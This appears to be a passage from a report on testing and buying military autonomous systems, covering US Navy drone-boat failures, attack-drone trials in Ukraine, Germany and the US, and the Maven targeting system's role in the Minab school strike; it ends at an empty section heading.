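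### Three failures in three months

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen stopped. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews worked through the night until 9 a.m. to tow them ashore.

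Four sailors described the problem in unusually strong terms in a routine follow-up report. They complained of continuous security and safety violations and wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

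The second failure happened on 23 June in Channel Islands Harbor, California, while a support boat was towing a drone boat out to sea. The drone's engine started, and the drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy halted the experiment for a safety review and added procedures, but would not say whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command. Reuters later identified the drone as a product of BlackSea Technologies, a Maryland company.

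In July, during another test off California, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's side at speed, flew over its deck and landed in the water. One boat came from BlackSea and the other from its Texan rival Saronic. The public learned of the crash in August, when Reuters obtained videos.

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. Neither the Navy nor the vendors have published a technical explanation, but the account is plausible because the May boats had also rejected instructions from software supplied by another company.

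### Boats from one company, software from another

The Navy was buying hulls and autonomy software separately. BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) is a speedboat about five metres long. The US Navy's *Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC)* (2025) describes several government and industry teams developing autonomy software for it.

This arrangement avoids the dependence on a single vendor that has troubled the F-35. If the Navy dislikes one company's autonomy software, it can try another's on the same hull. But each new pairing can fail even when both products work on their own. For example, a boat might reject a late message as invalid and stop, while the autonomy software still lists it as moving and sends other boats through the same water. Each vendor could truthfully report that its own product had passed its tests. The Navy therefore has to pay somebody to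 test the combination, and to repeat the tests when either vendor changes its code.

The failures also show that whether a response is safe depends on what is nearby. Stopping is sensible for a lone boat that receives an instruction it cannot interpret, but a boat that stops in the middle of a formation becomes an obstacle, as the July crash demonstrated. A specification for one boat could easily miss this danger because it appears only when several boats operate together.

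The towing accident looks easier to prevent. A boat under tow should not have been able to respond to the command, whoever or whatever sent it. A physical switch that cuts off the engine would have guarded against both a software fault and a careless operator.

Part of the difficulty comes from the Navy's ambition to have boats that travel in swarms without human command. The software for this would be hard to write under a different contract too. Ukraine's sea drones, which have badly damaged Russia's Black Sea Fleet, are mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each, while the Navy may pay as much as a few million dollars per boat.

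### Where the money went afterwards

After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, whose autonomy software controlled some of the boats. No other contract is known to have been affected. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and capability of its product. The pause suggests that officials suspected the software or its link to the boats, but they did not say so publicly.

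The boatbuilders kept their business after the collision. The Navy had bought its early GARCs partly through a fund for getting small companies' technology to troops quickly, and it awarded a production contract in July 2024, a year before the collision. By January 2025 it had committed more than $160 million and wanted 32 boats a month, according to DefenseScoop. Wilson (2025) reported in *BlackSea Technologies enters MASC competition with new USV family* that, two months after the collision, BlackSea was building one GARC a day and competing to supply larger vessels.

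Saronic started with prototype agreements totalling more than $34 million. On 16 May 2025 it signed an other transaction agreement with the Navy worth up to $392 million. DefenseScoop's *Navy moves to buy autonomous maritime drones from Saronic via $392M OTA* reported that the Navy awarded nearly $197 million of this in July, the month of the collision. It is unclear whether the award came before or after the crash. In December the Navy secretary, John Phelan, praised the purchase for going "from prototype to production in under a year", according to gCaptain.

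It is also unclear whether the Navy changed its dealings with Anduril after the May trial. The Navy put its drone-boat buying office under review because of a series of setbacks, and a senior Pentagon official questioned whether some of the boats were cost-effective.

The Navy was paying for production while it was still learning how the boats behaved together, much as the Pentagon did with the F-35. Continuing to buy hulls may still have been reasonable if the fault lay in another company's software. The risk is also smaller with speedboats than with fighter jets, because losing one or stopping orders costs the Navy far less. That advantage is smaller for larger boats. In September 2026 the Navy announced contracts with three companies for 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels at around $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*), or roughly $1.2 billion in all.

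### The same boats at war

Both kinds of boat went to the Middle East during the 2026 war with Iran. In March the Pentagon told Reuters that GARCs had patrolled for more than 450 hours and covered over 2,200 nautical miles. Citing a person briefed on the matter, Jeans (2026) also reported in *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* that one GARC had recently become inoperable during another failed test in the region. The Pentagon declined to discuss the incident.

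The patrol figures are evidence that the boats can do useful work, but they imply an average speed of about five knots. The July collision happened at high speed, so slow patrols provide little evidence of whether the Navy has solved that problem. The patrols also totalled only 450 hours. If dangerous failures occur at a steady rate, 450 hours without one would show, with 95% confidence, only that they happen less than once every 150 hours on average.

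Saronic's boat, the Corsair, has had a better public record this year. It rescued a helicopter crew downed at sea, according to *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026). On 12 July 2026, about a year after the collision, three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas. US Central Command called it the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026). The Corsair can carry 1,000 pounds and reach 35 knots.

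The strike shows that the Navy's fast purchase produced a weapon commanders were willing to use. It is not evidence that the Corsair can choose targets safely, because people can select a fixed target such as a base in advance. A strike on a target chosen that way would count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. Hunting for ships in a crowded strait would be much harder.

### "We do fail … a lot"

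Anduril gave the fullest defence of the vendors' approach in November 2025, when Reuters and The Wall Street Journal published lists of the company's failures. Two of its Altius drones had crashed in Air Force tests that month. In August a mechanical problem had damaged the engine of its uncrewed fighter before a planned flight, and an interceptor drone had crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril wrote in a blog post that "We do fail … a lot". A spokesperson told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that failure was a "natural – and intentional" part of improving a product.

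Madeline Hart, who co-wrote a book with Palantir's technology chief, defended Anduril by rightly arguing that an explosion is better on a test range than on a battlefield. A vendor that never fails a test may be setting easy tests, as the Army did for the Sergeant York when it flew drones in straight lines. Punishing every failure would also encourage companies to hide faults.

But the argument only works if the failure leads to a better product. The vendor or the military has to find the fault before troops depend on the weapon, record it, correct it, and repeat the conditions that caused it. The Army found and recorded the Patriot's misidentification fault but did not correct it. The public record on the drone boats is incomplete:

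| Failure in 2025 | Found before fielding? | Recorded? | Corrected? | Tried again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats stopped, May | Yes, in a trial | Yes, in the sailors' report | Unclear | Unclear |
| Support boat capsized, June | In a trial, but a Navy squadron had received GARCs in 2024 | Yes, in a Navy investigation | New procedures; source of the command undisclosed | Unclear |
| Boats collided, July | In a trial, but the Navy was already buying both boats in quantity | Yes, on video | Software contract paused; fault undisclosed | Unclear |

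The Navy may have corrected all three faults and tested the boats again in private. If so, publishing a short account of the changes could strengthen the vendors' case. Anduril published details of problems with Lattice and two of its drones, but only after Reuters asked about them. In July 2026, Anduril announced that Lattice had repeatedly tracked an undersea drone in a naval exercise, in a press release that Seapower carried as *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026). That exercise did not repeat the May trial, because tracking one drone is a different task from commanding 30 boats.

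Anduril said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. Without that number, it is impossible to judge reliability from "hundreds of tests", which could include five failures or 100.

One of the reported problems arose in combat, so it can't be defended as the kind of failure that tests are meant to find. Ukrainian troops complained that Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation. Early combat use can still teach a vendor a great deal, and Ukraine may have preferred an imperfect drone to none. But the same navigation failure would be more dangerous in a drone that was choosing something to attack.

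### Buying weapons as commercial products

A government buying a fighter's radar can't compare prices in shops, as it can for laptops, so it needs to know what the radar cost to make. A 1962 law therefore requires vendors on many large contracts to certify that their cost and pricing data are accurate, complete and current. If a vendor knowingly submits false data, the government can reduce the contract price.

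Commercial products are exempt, however much they cost. Congress has gradually widened the definition to include military technology that is merely "of a type" that ordinary customers use. The lawyer Amos Toh and the defence spending analyst Julia Gledhill object to this in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025). They point out that the Pentagon has classed Anduril's autonomous underwater drones as commercial, although it is hard to see who else would buy them in that form. Honeywell doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine when the government accepted the engine as a commercial item.

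Toh and Gledhill were responding to defence bills that Congress was debating in October 2025. The Senate's version would have treated everything that "nontraditional" defence contractors sell as commercial, even products heavily customised for the military. It would have let the Pentagon mass-produce some new technologies without prototyping them first. It would also have created a testing route that relied substantially on vendors' own tests.

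They fear that the government would lose track of performance as well as cost. Their main example is a combat headset. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a $22 billion other transaction agreement to develop it. Four years later, auditors found that officials had still not defined how acceptable the headset had to be to soldiers. By 2025 the Army had spent $1.5 billion without selecting an effective prototype, and Anduril was taking over the work.

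Supporters of commercial rules argue that certification is unrealistic for software because companies cannot easily put a figure on investments such as training and development. They also argue that collecting the data slows purchases. New companies may decide that selling to the Pentagon is not worth the paperwork, leaving only established vendors who know how to handle it. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told Congress in 2023 that the normal buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting Replicator's timetable except in very limited circumstances. Private investment strengthens the case because taxpayers do not pay directly for a company's early failures. Anduril, for example, told a House committee that it was "spending our own money" to develop weapons.

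Toh and Gledhill reply that companies already track these costs as part of normal business. They also cite a 2022 GAO study, which found that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts do not require certified data, so the requirement can hardly explain most delays. This is a strong argument about speed but a weaker one about competition, since companies put off by the rules never appear in the contract statistics.

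The argument about cost data matters less for safety than the one about tests. Knowing Saronic's wage bill would not have prevented a collision, and nobody has connected any of the three boat failures to the commercial exemption. A buyer that overpays has less left for testing, but that link is indirect. Relying on vendors' own tests is more dangerous, especially when rapid prototypes already tend to avoid oversight by the operational test office. Each company would test its own product, but the 2025 failures seem to have occurred largely where one company's product had to work with another's.

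Congress could exempt a small company from certifying its costs but still require it to hand over its failure logs and the specification for how its software communicates with other products, and to give government testers enough access to run the combined system. The company already needs most of this to improve its boats, so providing it should add little delay.

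## Attack drones bought by live trial in Ukraine, Germany and the United States

Sailors complained that the US Navy's drone boats put them in danger, but officials elsewhere decided what the Navy would buy next. In Ukraine, front-line units choose many of their own drones and can stop ordering a model that fails. Germany and the United States have also begun buying attack drones after soldiers have tried rival models. Buying quickly might be fairly safe when done this way, because the people who test the weapon also have to rely on it and so have good reason to reject a bad one.

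A person still picks the target for most of these drones. The pilot marks a vehicle on a screen, and software then steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Engineers call this terminal guidance. Under Directive 3000.09, a US drone that works this way counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, so a user trial may be the hardest test it faces.

### Ukraine's weapons marketplace

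Brave1 is a Ukrainian government programme that supports defence companies. Its online shop, Brave1 Market, lists more than 800 products, including drones, ground robots and jammers. Military units earn "ePoints" for destroying enemy targets and for tasks such as reconnaissance. They spend the points by ordering directly from a vendor, and the state pays and arranges delivery, according to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

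Drones ordered through the marketplace arrive in 10 days on average and supplement what units get from central supplies (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence). According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*, more than 400 units were using the marketplace by July 2026, and the United States has recently built a close copy for its own forces.

Official approval has also become much faster. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Washington think tank the Carnegie Endowment by former US Army aviation officer Jake Steckler (2026), reports that Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system and can now do it in as little as two weeks. Units can also spend points on some drones that the ministry has not approved (United24 Media) and on components to modify their drones (the ministry's announcement, *The military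 can exchange e-Points for drone and technology components*). If a unit modifies an unapproved drone, its own trial may be the only one the drone gets. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his comrades did not worry about new technology failing at the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

Vendors get direct feedback on failures from units near the front through the ordering system (Janes), and some crews talk to the manufacturer in a group chat. A sergeant near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, told the German broadcaster DW that the HF-1 attack drone gave poor results at first, but that its German maker, Helsing, improved it after complaints. He said it now hits more than half its targets in that area (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). It is less clear how often vendors change their software, though a vendor that falls behind enemy countermeasures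 will probably lose customers.

### What combat tests, and what it misses

Combat is the most realistic test of a drone, and Steckler cites a figure of about 9,000 drones launched a day in Ukraine. That is three times the number of flawless trials needed to show 99.9% reliability. In principle, Ukraine could gather evidence about rare faults that no test range could provide.

Those 9,000 drones include many models running different software. The calculation also works only if somebody records every failure, but the points system records successes. A crew gains nothing by reporting that its drone hit a farmer's car, and if the link failed before impact, the crew may never find out what the drone hit.

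A unit quickly notices when a drone fails to start, loses its signal or misses, because the unit suffers for it. It also has strong reason to reject a drone that attacks friendly forces. But a drone that sometimes hits civilian vehicles could keep selling well, because the victims have no say in the next order. Commanders or investigators would have to collect reports of such strikes separately and pass them to the vendor.

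The public evidence on terminal guidance has the same gap. A March 2025 CSIS report, cited by Steckler, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit that used to need five to ten drones to reach one target would now need fewer than two, and one Ukrainian company sells the guidance module for $300. But Steckler writes that the strikes are still imprecise. The figures also measure only how many drones arrive, not whether they hit what the pilot chose or whether the pilot chose correctly.

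Ukraine still relies heavily on people. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and Steckler found that every uncrewed system there needs at least one. In August 2025, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, said that AI was in use almost everywhere but "can make mistakes".

### Stark's four misses

Germany's army ordered batches of two models of attack drone in April 2025 so that troops could try them over an extended period before any main purchase (Calibre Defence's *Germany orders loitering munitions from Stark and Helsing*). The models were the Virtus, from Stark, a Berlin company founded in 2024, and Helsing's HX-2, which weighs 12 kilograms and takes off from a catapult.

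That October, the Financial Times reported that the Virtus had missed in all four strike attempts with British and German forces, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). Two of the misses came during a British Army exercise in Kenya, where one drone caught fire on impact after a battery fault (The Jerusalem Post). *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark* (Resilience Media) quotes an off-the-record source as saying both drones missed "considerably". In the German trial, a Virtus reportedly crashed in woodland.

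Stark replied that the exercises were experimental and that it had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya. It added that the version used in Ukraine works differently, with help from a reconnaissance drone (Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*). Both accounts can be true because a mission may succeed without a strike.

Four attempts are very few. If p is the drone's true hit rate and the attempts are independent, the chance of four misses in a row is (1 − p)⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives

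1 − p = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47, so p ≈ 0.53

At 95% confidence, the four misses show only that the Virtus's hit rate was no more than about 53%. The drone could have been useless, or it could have been capable of hitting half its targets and missed all four by chance.

Two months later, however, General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior soldier, cited hit probabilities above 90% for both drones after army trials in the Altmark region. If attempts are independent, a drone that hits 90% of the time has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing four times in a row, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. Stark may have improved the drone, or the December trials may have been easier. A single fault, such as a wrong setting, may also have caused several of the misses. In that case the attempts were not independent, and the four misses are weaker evidence of a low hit rate than the calculation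 suggests.

### Helsing's drone at the front

The HX-2 did much better on test ranges. All 17 of its flights in German trials in October 2025 were successful, according to DroneXL (2026).

Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Ukraine had put off ordering more HF-1 drones from the German company Helsing. The drone had trouble taking off, and some of the AI components meant to let it fly by itself were missing (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026, *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*). According to a presentation by Germany's defence ministry, only 25% of the drones could launch in front-line tests by one Ukrainian regiment, and about 40% of the HF-1s delivered to Ukraine were still in storage (Kyiv Post).

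The newspaper Welt soon found a Ukrainian document that recorded the HX-2 hitting its target in five of 14 cases. Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* says the misses were mostly due to the drone's own weaknesses, including unstable video and awkward touch controls, rather than Russian air defences. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes what appears to be the same hit rate, given as 36%, to Russian jamming. The explanations overlap, since jamming can also make video unstable, but they would require different fixes.

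One Ukrainian unit scored hits or near hits in about 40% of its missions. IMI (2026), a German group that opposes the purchase, quotes Welt as reporting that nearly a fifth of the unit's drones crashed at launch or were lost in flight to jamming or defects. Helsing's engineers went to the front with the unit, whose leader said they later called the experience a "cold shower".

Helsing disputed this account, saying that the unit that ran the latest front-line tests had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones and that the HX-2 had scored at or close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya (Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*). It also told DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown at the front in sufficient numbers for a fundamental assessment. The 14 missions are too few for such an assessment, and so are the 17 flights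 in Germany.

In spring 2026, American and British soldiers tested the HX-2 in Lithuania while other troops jammed it, and the drone hit 15 of 17 targets (razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*). The table gives the 95% confidence limit for each result.

| Trial | Result | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Virtus, Kenya and Germany, 2025 | 0 hits in 4 | At most 53% |
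| HX-2, Germany, October 2025 | 17 successful flights in 17 | At least 84% |
| HX-2, Ukrainian front | 5 hits in 14 | At most 61% |
| HX-2, Lithuania, spring 2026 | 15 hits in 17 | At least 67% |

The results from Ukraine and Lithuania differ too much for chance to be a likely explanation. Helsing may have corrected faults between the two. But an exercise with some jamming may still be much easier than the front, because the Russian army has spent years learning to stop drones. Army Recognition lists decoys, camouflage and bad weather among the other things that could defeat the HX-2's software.

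DW's reporter saw some of these problems near Pokrovsk in March 2026. The motor failed to start, and then the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. The crew had picked a clear day, but the sky clouded over after takeoff and the pilot could not navigate well enough to continue. On the next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. The senior sergeant still wanted to keep the drone, because it was fast and he thought the Russians had nothing comparable. His verdict seems sensible given his military needs, and it shows that users will accept a good deal of unreliability if a failure only means that the drone doesn't reach its target.

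The crew's commander also said that the HX-2 can find targets by itself and propose them to the pilot, but cannot yet tell whether a vehicle is already destroyed. Striking an abandoned wreck only wastes a drone, but striking one with medics around it could injure or kill them. The pilot has to catch the mistake on a video link that may be poor.

### What Germany can refuse

On 25 February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved first contracts of almost €270 million each for attack drones from Stark and Helsing. The drones are for a German brigade in Lithuania that is due to have its first drone unit in 2027. To save months, soldiers are testing the drones and training on them at the same time. Defense News (2026) points out that this usually increases the risk with new technology.

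The Bundestag's budget committee attached conditions to address the risk. The government can cancel a contract if the drone fails its qualification tests, and the defence ministry must report regularly on progress. Lawmakers also capped each contract at €1 billion and must vote again to exceed that (Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026)). The ministry had wanted options worth up to €1.46 billion with Helsing and €2.86 billion with Stark. A possible third contract, with the arms maker Rheinmetall, would give the government another supplier.

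These terms give Germany much more leverage than the Pentagon had over the F-35. STARK (2026) says it will deliver several thousand drones within two years, but only after they qualify. The government has kept to that condition so far. The Virtus finished its live-warhead trials in August 2026 and the HX-2 finished in mid-November, but the firm orders still covered only qualification (Großwald, *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification*, 2026). *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the procurement office expects first deliveries and troop training before the end of the year.

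The right to cancel is useful only if the test that triggers it is good. A photograph from the live trials, in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), shows a Virtus flying low towards an old Leopard tank in front of a field. This tests a warhead well, but a tank standing alone cannot show whether the software would propose a tractor as a target, or whether a tired operator would approve it. Breuer's 90% has the same limitation because it is a hit rate, which a drone could reach while proposing many wrong targets.

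The contracts also contain an "innovation clause", which is supposed to keep the drones up to date for years (Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026)). The army would be safer if the contracts also specified which updates require another trial, and made the company pay for that trial if the new version fails.

### The Pentagon's Gauntlets

The United States started its Drone Dominance Program in December 2025, with $1 billion and a target of buying more than 200,000 small drones by 2027. It buys them through competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the companies' drones. The first, at Fort Benning in Georgia, led to orders for about 30,000 drones.

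In the second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson in Colorado, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies. All 11 types in the long-distance trials reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of the drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the leading companies. Perennial Autonomy came first in "deep strike", meaning attacks beyond the reach of enemy defences, and Neros came first in fighting in confined spaces.

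A company's rank determines how many drones it sells. Neros got an order for 14,000 and Perennial one for 8,000 (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*). The scoring rules therefore work much like a specification, and companies will design their drones to earn points.

Neither Harper nor Terrill gives a formula for the scores. Steckler writes that the tasks in the first Gauntlet covered ease of use and speed of production. The winner, with 99.3 points out of 100, was a Ukrainian design that trails a fibre-optic cable back to its pilot. Jamming can't block signals sent through the cable, so it solves the same problem that AI terminal guidance is meant to solve. Officials say the second group of drones is cheaper than the first, but it is unclear whether price counted towards the score or only towards the orders.

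The evidence on safety is thinner still:

| Possible measure | Published evidence from the Gauntlets |
|---|---|
| Range | Results for both competitions |
| Ease of use, speed of production | Among the scored tasks in the first |
| Jamming | Perennial says its drones worked in "heavily contested conditions"; no test figures |
| Attacks on wrong targets | None |
| Safe behaviour after a fault or lost link | None |

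The Pentagon may have measured the last two without publishing them. But 1,858 sorties, or about 81 for each type of drone, would have been too few to show that a drone rarely attacks the wrong target. If one type had flown all 81 without doing so, the army could conclude with 95% confidence only that it attacks the wrong target in fewer than about 4% of flights. In an order of 14,000 drones, that would still allow about 500 such attacks.

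Many of those attacks would be the operator's mistake, since Neros says its drone flies itself to a target the operator has selected. But the software has to keep tracking that target, and if it switches to a passing bus while the radio link is jammed, the operator can't call the drone off.

American soldiers also have less power than Ukrainian ones to refuse a drone once the Pentagon has bought it. From 2014, the Army paired its Apache attack helicopters with a reconnaissance drone called the Shadow, which needed a long take-off procedure and could not fly in weather that the Apache could. Units began leaving it at home when they went to war, but nobody was obliged to act on their rejection of it. The Army continued the project until 2025, because its culture rewarded persistence and officers in the field had few ways to pass on bad news. Steckler served in a squadron that the Army named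 its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the scheme. A Gauntlet improves on this by collecting operators' opinions before the purchase, but the power to stop a second order after a bad first one will matter more.

### The case for speed

Steckler's main argument is that slow adoption also does harm. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon took years to answer urgent requests for mine-resistant vehicles, and hundreds of soldiers and marines died as a result. He argues that in a war for national survival, fielding a weapon too late can be as deadly as fielding it too soon. He also doubts that an army can catch up once a major war begins, because it would have to change its training, supply system and tactics as well as buy the drones.

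A long test programme does not guarantee a safe product either. The US Navy ordered an uncrewed helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, in 2012 and did not clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give up the aircraft.

But Steckler gives just as many examples of haste. American troops in Vietnam got the M-16 rifle before it was reliable. The THAAD missile defence system failed test after test in the 1990s, and its manufacturer blamed rushed development and poor quality control. THAAD took 16 years from contract to fielding, so the rush didn't save time. The Switchblade attack drone, a large part of what the Replicator programme delivered, did badly against jamming in Ukraine because its early tests had been too limited.

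He therefore wants the Pentagon to modernise testing rather than cut it. He would hire specialists to attack autonomous systems as an enemy would, by deceiving their sensors or corrupting their training data. He would also give soldiers ranges where they can routinely crash drones, and anonymous channels for reporting equipment that doesn't work. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks makes a similar point about the Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing rules not required by law. The article agrees that many of the old barriers had to go, but questions whether the department can evaluate systems before deploying them.

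Steckler thinks trials by the soldiers who will use them may be enough for cheap drones with narrow capabilities, while complex systems need more scrutiny. This works well for a drone that a pilot steers all the way, because a bad one wastes a few hundred dollars and the crew sends another. It works less well as autonomy gets cheaper. A $300 module can already take over the last part of the flight, and a later version might search for its own targets for about the same price. Cost would then be a poor guide to how much testing a drone needs, as it already is for the Pentagon's oversight list.

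Extra tests need not take long, because operators will already fly well over a thousand sorties in the third Gauntlet, which should start about six months after the second. The Pentagon could park buses, tractors and friendly vehicles among the targets, cut the radio link in mid-flight, and take points off for every wrong hit. Since a company's rank determines the size of its orders, companies would have a reason to correct these mistakes before selling the drones.

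## The Maven targeting system and the Minab school strike

In the drone trials, soldiers picked a target and software steered the weapon into it. The Maven Smart System is used at an earlier stage, to gather intelligence and suggest what to attack, and people decide whether to strike. US forces used it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, when they hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The buildings they hit included a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children.

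Maven is decision-support software, not an autonomous weapon, so the senior review under Directive 3000.09 does not seem to cover it. But if Maven suggests the wrong building and nobody notices, people can die just as they could if an autonomous weapon made the mistake.

### From drone footage to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 as a pilot with Palantir, Google and other companies, which developed software to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), traces the project's growth into a permanent programme with its own budget. Maven now also draws on phone locations, social media, radar and infrared sensors. Palantir's Maven Smart System gives military staff access to all of this in one place.

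*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which condenses hours or days of work into minutes. The system can suggest targets and help staff decide how to hit them, including which munitions to use and how much fuel the mission needs. Anthropic's language model Claude scans and summarises documents for it. Toh and Ayoub describe a larger role, in which the military used Claude to analyse intelligence and identify targets in Iran. Even if Claude only summarises documents, it can affect the choice of target by leaving out the one sentence that mentions a school.

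People do much of the work of selecting a fixed target, such as a naval base, long before a war. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the military has compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

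The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times what it budgeted in 2024. In 2025 the Army merged all 75 of its Palantir contracts into one agreement, which includes Maven licences. The agreement could be worth up to $10 billion over ten years, but Toh and Ayoub list only $71 million of that as committed.

### How accurate was it?

The best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. In near-perfect conditions, Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers. In snow, the software's score fell to 30%. Air Force Times gives much the same percentages but describes 60% as the overall score for all objects, so it is unclear exactly what the test measured. Air Force Times was still quoting the 2024 data after the Minab strike, which suggests that newer figures were not easy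 to find. The software may have improved a good deal since 2024.

The figures also don't include how often Maven mistook something else for a tank. They are of little use for understanding the Minab strike, where the target was a building on a known site. Software that recognised every tank in the snow could still suggest a school as a target if the military's own records listed the school as part of a naval base.

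### How a school became a target

The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that was originally part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found that the school was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images from 2016 showed that the school also had its own entrance, and one from December 2025 showed many people apparently playing in the yard. These details come from a CNN report of 7 July, which Yuan (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, summarised for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

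Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated information provided by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The missile struck at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing began (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Just Security identifies it as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to operate among the countries in the war, and describes more than one hit on the school. The weapon therefore seems to have worked and gone where the military sent it.

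EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's count of 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children.

The US military had several chances to notice the school:

| Chance to notice | What was available | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of the target list | Images from 2016 showing the fence and separate entrance | Nobody updated the entry |
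| Warnings in the databases | Notices that the information needed updating before use | Senior commanders bypassed them |
| Search of public sources | The school's entry in Iranian business listings | Analysts missed it or did not add it to the database |
| Final review before the strike | Image from December 2025 with people in the yard | Unclear whether anyone compared it with older images |

### Nine months without an official finding

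A US official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the school site. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported in July that the first two stages of the usual damage assessment took less than a week and pointed to US responsibility. By early July the Pentagon had not requested the third stage, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a notable strike.

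A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying an independent inquiry by an officer outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage. The officer submitted findings in April. The official said Central Command then needed to investigate further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the probe into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would stay unpublished until after the elections of 3 November. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor. President Trump has accepted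 that old intelligence or a US mistake is "possible" but doubts that there can be a conclusive report.

The secrecy could make another mistake more likely. Cohen's sources said that only a handful of officers could see what the inquiry had learned from interviews, although commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the information. The people who buy and test Maven may not have seen it either.

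### Was the software at fault?

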